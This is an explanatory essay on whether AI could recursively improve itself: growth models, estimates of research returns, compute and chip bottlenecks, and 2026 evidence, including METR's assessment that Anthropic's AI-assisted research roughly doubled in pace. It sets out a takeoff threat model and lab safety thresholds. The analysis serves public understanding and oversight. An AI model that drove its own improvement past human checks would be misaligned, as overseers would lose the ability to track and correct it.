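When *p* is 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *p* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so *A* keeps rising but falls ever further behind exponential growth. When *p* is 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.93 years and each later one takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. *A* therefore doubles infinitely many times within about 7.2 years, growing past every finite value. This is a finite-time singularity, and the curve is a hyperbola like von Foerster's population curve.

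Suppose an AI's capability, *A*, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *kAᵖ* per year. If *p* is above 1, *A* becomes infinite after 1/(*k*(*p* − 1)) years. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *p* is below 1, it is slower than exponential. When *k* is ln 2 (about 0.69), the values of *A* after two years are 3.4, 4 and 5.1 for *p* = 0.8, 1 and 1.2, so someone with rough measurements could easily mistake one kind of growth for another.

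### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new ideas. Applied to AI, it is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ measures crowding. It is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, for instance, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as *A* rises.

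If the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers did too.

AI changes this because better AI is itself a larger research staff. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power that runs it. If AI does all the research, then *L* = *C* × *A*, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

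d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

When *C* is fixed, this becomes the first equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers add more to progress than the harder ideas take away.

The literature uses the letter *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent *p*. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses it for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort, as do Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who study AI takeoff. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *p* is 1.1 and λ/β is 1.2.

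The ratio *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 1, a doubling of total research doubles efficiency, so the same chips do twice as much research a year. The next doubling of the total requires twice as much research and therefore takes as long as the last one. If *r* is 1.2, efficiency rises 2.3-fold instead, and the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time.

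The value of *r* alone doesn't determine how fast growth would accelerate. A λ of 0.12 and a β of 0.1 also give an *r* of 1.2, but a *p* of only 1.02. With *k* at 0.693, *A* would become infinite after 72 years, compared with about 14 years when *p* is 1.1.

### Estimates of the returns

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* can be estimated by dividing the first rate by the second. Both are hard to measure in practice.

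Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from Epoch AI, where all three worked, puts the returns to research effort at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could be above it given the size of the error.

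They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate was above 1 in all four, but the difference was never statistically significant. For each field they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing in it. They estimated about 0.25 for the American economy, so software research seems to bring unusually high returns.

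*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its estimate with earlier ones, including those by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Tom Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Data | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several fields of software (Eth and Davidson) | none | 1–4 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
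| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI efficiency, mainly the cost of running models (Tadepalli's own) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The estimates are also not independent evidence for an explosion, since several use the same few measurements of progress.

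Tadepalli's calculation shows how much depends on those measurements. He combines four estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves. The highest, a 3.2-fold gain each year, comes from the falling price of reaching a given score on a science test with models that anyone can download. The lowest is only about 9 per cent a year, because it leaves out improvements that help large models more than small ones. Research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain by the logarithm of yearly staff growth gives an *r* of 1.4 with the highest estimate and 0.1 with the lowest. His combined estimate, a 2.5-fold gain each year, gives 1.07.

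Measuring research effort is no easier. Erdil and colleagues note that for a chess engine, one could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count usually grows faster, because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in effort means a lower *r*. They also warn that often no measure of effort explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that effort makes no difference, so the data must be too poor to show its effect.

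### When AI does only part of the research

An *r* above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI does all the research, as the derivation assumes. While people still do part of the work, doubling AI's efficiency may not double the amount of research done.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of AI's capability to greater efficiency. Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. They set the returns to research at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and on their figures a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double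 research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has recently raised it by 9 per cent, though they think this figure is rising.

Tadepalli distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. An explosion needs both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same chips across more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

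The first problem is less serious the more that extra work on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument, research can go at most ten times as fast as it does now. With the moderate substitution in Tadepalli's central case, the limit is about 370 times the current speed.

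He then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the published ranges. Both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a more reliable result and suggests that his ceiling on human tasks may matter less than how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run.

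In his model, AI also never does all the research, so the model is a poor guide to what would happen once humans had no research tasks left.

### Computing power for experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Tadepalli leaves it out of his model. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the inputs to research, but they don't know how far extra thinking could replace it. Besides thinking and writing code, AI researchers train many trial models to find out which ideas work, and this uses chips. A million AI researchers with only as many chips for experiments as a thousand people had might spend most of their time waiting.

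If thinking and experiments matter equally, doubling both doubles research output, but doubling thinking alone multiplies it by only about 1.4, the square root of 2. With a fixed stock of chips, this halves the effective *r*, so an encouraging 1.2 becomes 0.6. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental computing and nothing can replace it, extra thinking eventually adds nothing.

Epoch AI lists this as a reason for caution about its own estimates. Software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because new hardware lets researchers try more complicated ideas. If so, past software progress partly depended on new chips, which a software-only explosion would not have. However, better software might reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could test more ideas on the same chips. Epoch AI leaves open whether this would be enough to make up for the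 lack of new chips.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of released models. This shows that companies find experiments worth paying for, but not how well more thinking could replace them. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure that substitution from how laboratories responded to changes in the price of staff and chips. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

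Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

Chips for the final training run could be another bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to a million adds no capability without more chips.

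This may exaggerate the limit. While companies were rapidly buying more chips, they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for others. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for other methods and might find improvements that earlier teams had no incentive to seek, though past data can't show how many.

### Three loops with different delays

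A shortage of chips limits self-improvement less if AI also helps to design and build them. The research organisation Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguishes three loops:

- **Software.** AI improves training methods, data and other programs. The main delay is training the next model, which takes about three months, though smaller changes to a finished model take less.
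- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips. Manufacturers then have to adapt their factories and produce a stock of the new chips, which takes many months.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips, including the mines and factories this requires. Building a new chip factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in that order, because software work happens entirely on computers and inside the laboratories. It puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 50 per cent with the software loop alone, 75 per cent with chip technology added and 90 per cent with all three. Forethought calls these odds very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

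The later loops have better odds because their returns appear higher. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Forethought expects less from doubling only the thinking, but probably still more than one doubling. In production, if robots can build more robots and everything else a chip factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots raises the return above 1. Scarce materials could lower the return, though innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

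The software feedback loop is the most likely to start first but the least likely to accelerate by itself. A software explosion could begin within months of full automation, while the more dependable loops would take years to have a strong effect.

Loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson and three co-authors worked out in 2026 how to combine them, and in the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade if it ran alone, but if better AI also earned enough money to buy chips that added 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. Applying this test in practice requires estimates of five more quantities, including how much economic output rises as AI improves, for which there is little direct evidence.

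Forethought also estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Software might become about a trillion times more efficient, and chips about a million times better. But enormous growth in *A* can mean much more modest growth in what AI can do. If capability keeps rising with computing power as it has recently, all the software gains together would amount to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models.

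### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation with *A*<sup>*p*</sup>, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this results from the form of the equation and need not be true of self-improvement.

He first replaces *A*<sup>*p*</sup> with any function *f*(*A*). The time *A* needs to grow by a small amount d*A* is d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time it needs to reach infinity is the sum of these times, the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting value upwards. If this integral is finite, there is a singularity; otherwise *A* never reaches infinity.

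The function *A* × log *A* falls between the two familiar cases. It grows faster than *A*, so each doubling is quicker than the last, with the hundredth taking about a hundredth of the time of the first. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. The result is double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's curve. Ord thinks such growth could occur if *A* counts AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the group grows. With continuous equations, though, only a narrow band of functions produces this growth, and a little crowding among researchers could push growth out of that band.

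The band becomes much wider when time is modeled in discrete steps instead of continuously. A laboratory trains a model, uses it to develop the next, and waits for the next to be ready. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

In an extreme case, each turn adds *A*<sup>2</sup> to *A*. If *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate *A*<sup>2</sup> a year, it becomes infinite after one year. If each turn instead takes a year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. It is still finite at any date, because only finitely many turns have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. With a fixed generation time, no finite gain per turn, however large, can produce a singularity.

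A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero, and they must shrink fast enough. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, both of which have to hold:

- The generation times *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total.
- *A* rises past every finite level if the turns continue without end.

The proof has three cases. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so *A* is still finite on that date. If *A* has a ceiling, it never exceeds it, even after infinitely many turns. If the total time is finite and *A* has no ceiling, all the turns are over by a fixed date, and *A* has passed every level before then.

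A singularity requires the turns to take a finite total time and *A* to grow without limit, and far exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. The gains are enormous, but the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the *n*th turn takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/*n* to *A*. These times add up to about 101 years, while the gains still add up without limit, so *A* becomes infinite after about a century. The second case also shows that growth can be slow for most of the time leading up to a mathematical singularity.

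Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the normal result of a strong loop. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after would be alarming, but if the pattern continued, *A* would still be finite on every date. Measurements over a limited period also can't show whether a singularity is coming, because both conditions concern the whole future of the process. An *r* above 1 in today's data is evidence of acceleration but doesn't establish a date on which progress becomes infinite.

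### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, published an early example of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose AI does the work that keeps computers doubling in speed. Each doubling makes the AI twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

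Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory can't produce new chips any faster.

| Doubling | Month it ends, no floor | Month it ends, one-month floor | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 times |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 4 times |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 8 times |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 16 times |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 32 times |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 | 64 times |
| 7 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 128 times |
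| 18 | just under 48 | 59.5 | about 262,000 times |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. After that, speed in the second doubles every month instead of reaching a singularity. This is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year, which people living through it might not find much more reassuring than a singularity.

With a floor of three months on each doubling, roughly the time Forethought gives for training a new model, computers at the end of year 5 would be 512 times as fast as at the start, instead of 262,000 times. A floor doesn't always make growth exponential. Growth becomes linear if each round of improvement adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, and it can stay faster than exponential if the percentage gains keep increasing.

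Solomonoff's example also assumes that later doublings are no harder than earlier ones and need no more money. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed doesn't have to double each time. The total time is still finite if the *n*th generation of machines is *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the instructions that organise its own work, already take seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements quickly. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI shortens the loops, continue at a fast exponential rate once they can get no shorter, and then level off near some limit.

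Ord stresses that none of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped, there would be no singularity or even lasting acceleration, but each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before. He suggests that laboratories might have to report their generation times, which outsiders could then track.

### What the models do not measure

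Good's argument was about intelligence, but *A* in these models usually stands for efficiency. When *A* rises, the same chips can do the work of more researchers, and Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. No one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli points out that the standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks to avoid it. But within each task, he still treats brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work done at a lower price. An AI with far better judgement than any human about which research to pursue would therefore count only as more efficient.

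Ord thinks the efficiency models may set a lower bound on progress, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that brought faster progress. He may be right, but the bound applies only to whatever *A* measures, so other abilities might not improve at all.

Measuring ability instead of efficiency doesn't solve the problem. Suppose *A* is the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time scores 100, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time scores 1,000. A system that never makes a mistake scores infinity, but this only means that it is right 100 per cent of the time on one kind of task. It might still be unable to learn a new skill.

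Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research for the loop to accelerate. AI might improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at running a hospital or judging which scientific question deserves ten years of effort. The narrow abilities could eventually help with the rest, for example by discovering how to learn from far fewer examples, but the growth equation does not model whether or when this would happen.

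## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

An AI company might report that its models do much of its research, that its models are improving faster than before, or that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Only the third would show the feedback loop Good described. A company could hand nearly all its programming to AI and still improve its models at the old pace if programming wasn't what limited its progress. Its models could also start improving faster because it bought more chips or had a good idea. Even if AI did cause a speed-up, progress might settle at the new speed instead of continuing to accelerate.

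El Louadi reviewed the record in November 2025 and found no case of lasting self-improvement. There is much more evidence from 2026, but nearly all of it comes from inside the AI companies.

### How much of the research AI does

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) cites company data showing that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved for use rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. This is a large change in how programmers work, but it is weak evidence that research is faster. Someone still has to decide what the code should do, and a model can raise its share without adding anything if it writes ten pages where a person would have written one.

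A better measure is Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. In September 2026 the company put this at 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. (Stan dates the 1 per cent to March.) Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work, so the index could be wrong if those models misjudge AI's contribution.

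This figure doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If the index measures shares of working time, Claude finishes its 26 per cent instantly, and people do the rest exactly as before, then research takes 74 per cent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do their 74 per cent about one and a half times as fast. They may well do so, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but the index doesn't count that help.

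The blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is little to base this projection on. The share can't pass 100 per cent, so its growth has to slow at some point, and the work that people still do in 2027 will probably be the work that is hardest for AI.

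OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. That seems about right for an intern, but it is a long way from Good's machine. OpenAI's next target is a model that can advance deep learning itself by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

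Most of these figures concern tasks that somebody has already defined. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried something harder in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked the original researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and newer models have appeared since, but the study suggests that an agent can run an experiment competently without producing a finding that an expert would accept. Counting code or completed tasks would miss this difference.

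Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected a gradual path from programming help to autonomous research. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Their answers suggested three stages, in which AI first speeds up researchers who remain in charge, then handles parts of a project by itself, and finally runs whole cycles of research. One professor predicted that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove the humans. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. On the evidence from 2026, the leading companies are somewhere between the first and second stages.

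### Whether progress has become faster

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits several curves, some straight and some bending upwards, to each of four measures of capability and checks which curve best predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, caused the acceleration. People developed that method, so the acceleration is consistent with ordinary human invention.

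Since then, publicly measured progress has looked fairly steady. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's flagship models GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), the best score rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year, which is well short of double the two-year rate.

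But the public record leaves out unreleased models. Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues had worried about this, and one called internal-only use a big risk factor because "there's just less information".

The best evidence so far from inside a company comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

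The team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, as thezvi notes in his extracts from the report.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. For example, if scores had been rising by 10 points a year, they would now be rising by 19.

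The unreleased models, especially the three that finished training between July and October, make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. thezvi writes that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3–3 |
| METR, Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
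| The same, under other choices of method | none | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | none |
| Ord, allowing for a larger training run | 1.4 | none |
| Anthropic, document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | none |
| Anthropic, document for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 | none |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error. The wider range beneath it shows how much the estimate changes when analysts choose different tests, models or methods, and its lower end implies hardly any acceleration. But Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, that almost every version of the analysis gave an estimate near two.

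Rodriguez considers Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds an extra 5, that year's 15-point rise looks like a 50% acceleration, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump. Allowing for such a jump, Ord gets 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. That may be true, but Ord can't examine the other evidence.

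Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 with all developers' models included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several limits that METR itself pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Tests could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. A test can't measure that kind of progress when most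 models already get nearly perfect scores.

This evidence makes a real acceleration at Anthropic likely, probably by a factor of more than 1.4. It doesn't establish an acceleration across the industry, because a company that started behind could double its pace by catching up while the most advanced companies kept moving at their usual speed.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and other causes account for a fifth of that, about 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

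METR reached the guess mostly by elimination. Its team was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so extra chips could not explain the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez explains that none of them accounts well for a speed-up that lasted a year. AI fits the timing better, since the change began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. One Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

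Ruling out other explanations works only if every possible cause has been considered, and outsiders can't know what they all are. Timing is also weak evidence in a field where several things change every month. An experiment that gave AI tools to some teams and not to others would be far more convincing, but companies have little reason to withhold useful tools from half their staff.

METR used to run experiments of roughly that kind with individual programmers. In trials with early-2025 models, AI slowed down experienced developers working on open-source software. METR's February progress report (2026) describes newer data in which AI seems to speed them up. By then the method was failing. Some developers expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it, so they refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. This removed the cases where AI would have helped most, so the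 raw data probably understate the effect. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Staff estimates are easier to collect but much less reliable. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

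A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast, but spends only a third of the day on it, finishes the whole job about 1.4 times as fast. People also use a fast tool for jobs that weren't worth the trouble without it. METR (2026), in its notes on a May survey of AI use, gives this as one reason why answers about speed probably overstate the value of AI's help. Value is what matters for research, but people find it harder to estimate.

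The largest weakness in the 80 per cent figure is that the public has to take it on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

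That reason is sensible, and also convenient for a company that has trade secrets and is preparing to go public. Its convenience doesn't make METR's judgement wrong. METR disclosed the cuts and has contradicted Anthropic before. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and outsiders can't tell how serious they were.

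### Whether the result fits Anthropic's own figures

If AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, the company has promised to protect its models more strongly against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely. The difference between a 1.9-fold and a 2.1-fold speedup therefore matters to Anthropic, but no available method is precise enough to distinguish them.

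In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

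The measurements hardly conflict. The figures of 1.5 and 1.7 that Anthropic gave with its models in the autumn fall within METR's overall range, and METR explained that its own estimate was above 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. The dispute was about whether an uncertain estimate should count as above or below a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

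METR had been more critical of an earlier risk report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since changed its answer. In the latest filing for its share sale, the company states that it has crossed its line, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

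### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace sounds like the start of an explosion. Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction shows why it may not be. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads, through AI's help with research, to half of another improvement of the same size. That half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

AI then doubles whatever progress people make, but if people stopped contributing, progress would die away.

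The figures from Cunningham and colleagues give a similar result. Their figure is 9 per cent more research effort for each point on the Epoch index. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which compounds to 47 per cent more research effort, whereas a self-sustaining loop would need roughly 100 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, 47 per cent is 0.56 of a doubling, and the same kind of calculation with 0.56 in place of a half gives about 2.3.

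That is close to what METR found, though two rough estimates can agree by luck. The comparison also leaves out time. The later terms of the sum arrive only after AI has helped build another model or two, so a company that has already doubled its pace within a year might be seeing the first terms of a much larger sum, or of one that never stops growing. We can't distinguish these possibilities from a single change of slope in October 2025. We would need to see a further change without a matching surge in staff or spending. Rodriguez reports that METR considers it possible that the speed-up is already increasing.

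Much of the public argument about whether AI is speeding up AI research has appeared on Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, who thinks the question matters less than people suppose. In a guest post there in September, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. He wrote that AI could automate only short stretches of research at OpenAI, and that there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. He also expected each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and said that keeping up the pace would take exponentially more money and chips.

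METR's report makes the last of these points out of date, at least for one company. The first still holds, and METR's findings support it, since staff told the team that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with only early signs of larger contributions of its own. But automating even a small part of a project can shorten it if that part took the longest. The second point, diminishing returns, doesn't by itself rule out an explosion if *r* is above 1.

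The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but object that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude from an economic model of AI speeding up AI research that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Rising difficulty alone wouldn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, since better AI also does more of the research. Rising costs are stronger evidence against a speedup, because they already include the savings from cheap AI labour. If those savings outweighed the growing difficulty, the cost of progress should be falling. But costs may be rising because companies are racing each other. Ten laboratories racing to make the same discovery spend far more than one laboratory taking its time would, so the average cost of a discovery can rise even if research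 is becoming easier.

Dwarkesh Patel, host of a podcast on AI and history, thinks AI will soon advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. He says AI research is such a task, and that it also rewards persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. By his estimate, each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Working at ten times human speed for 168 hours a week instead of 40 would give 42 times as much, which is close to his figure.

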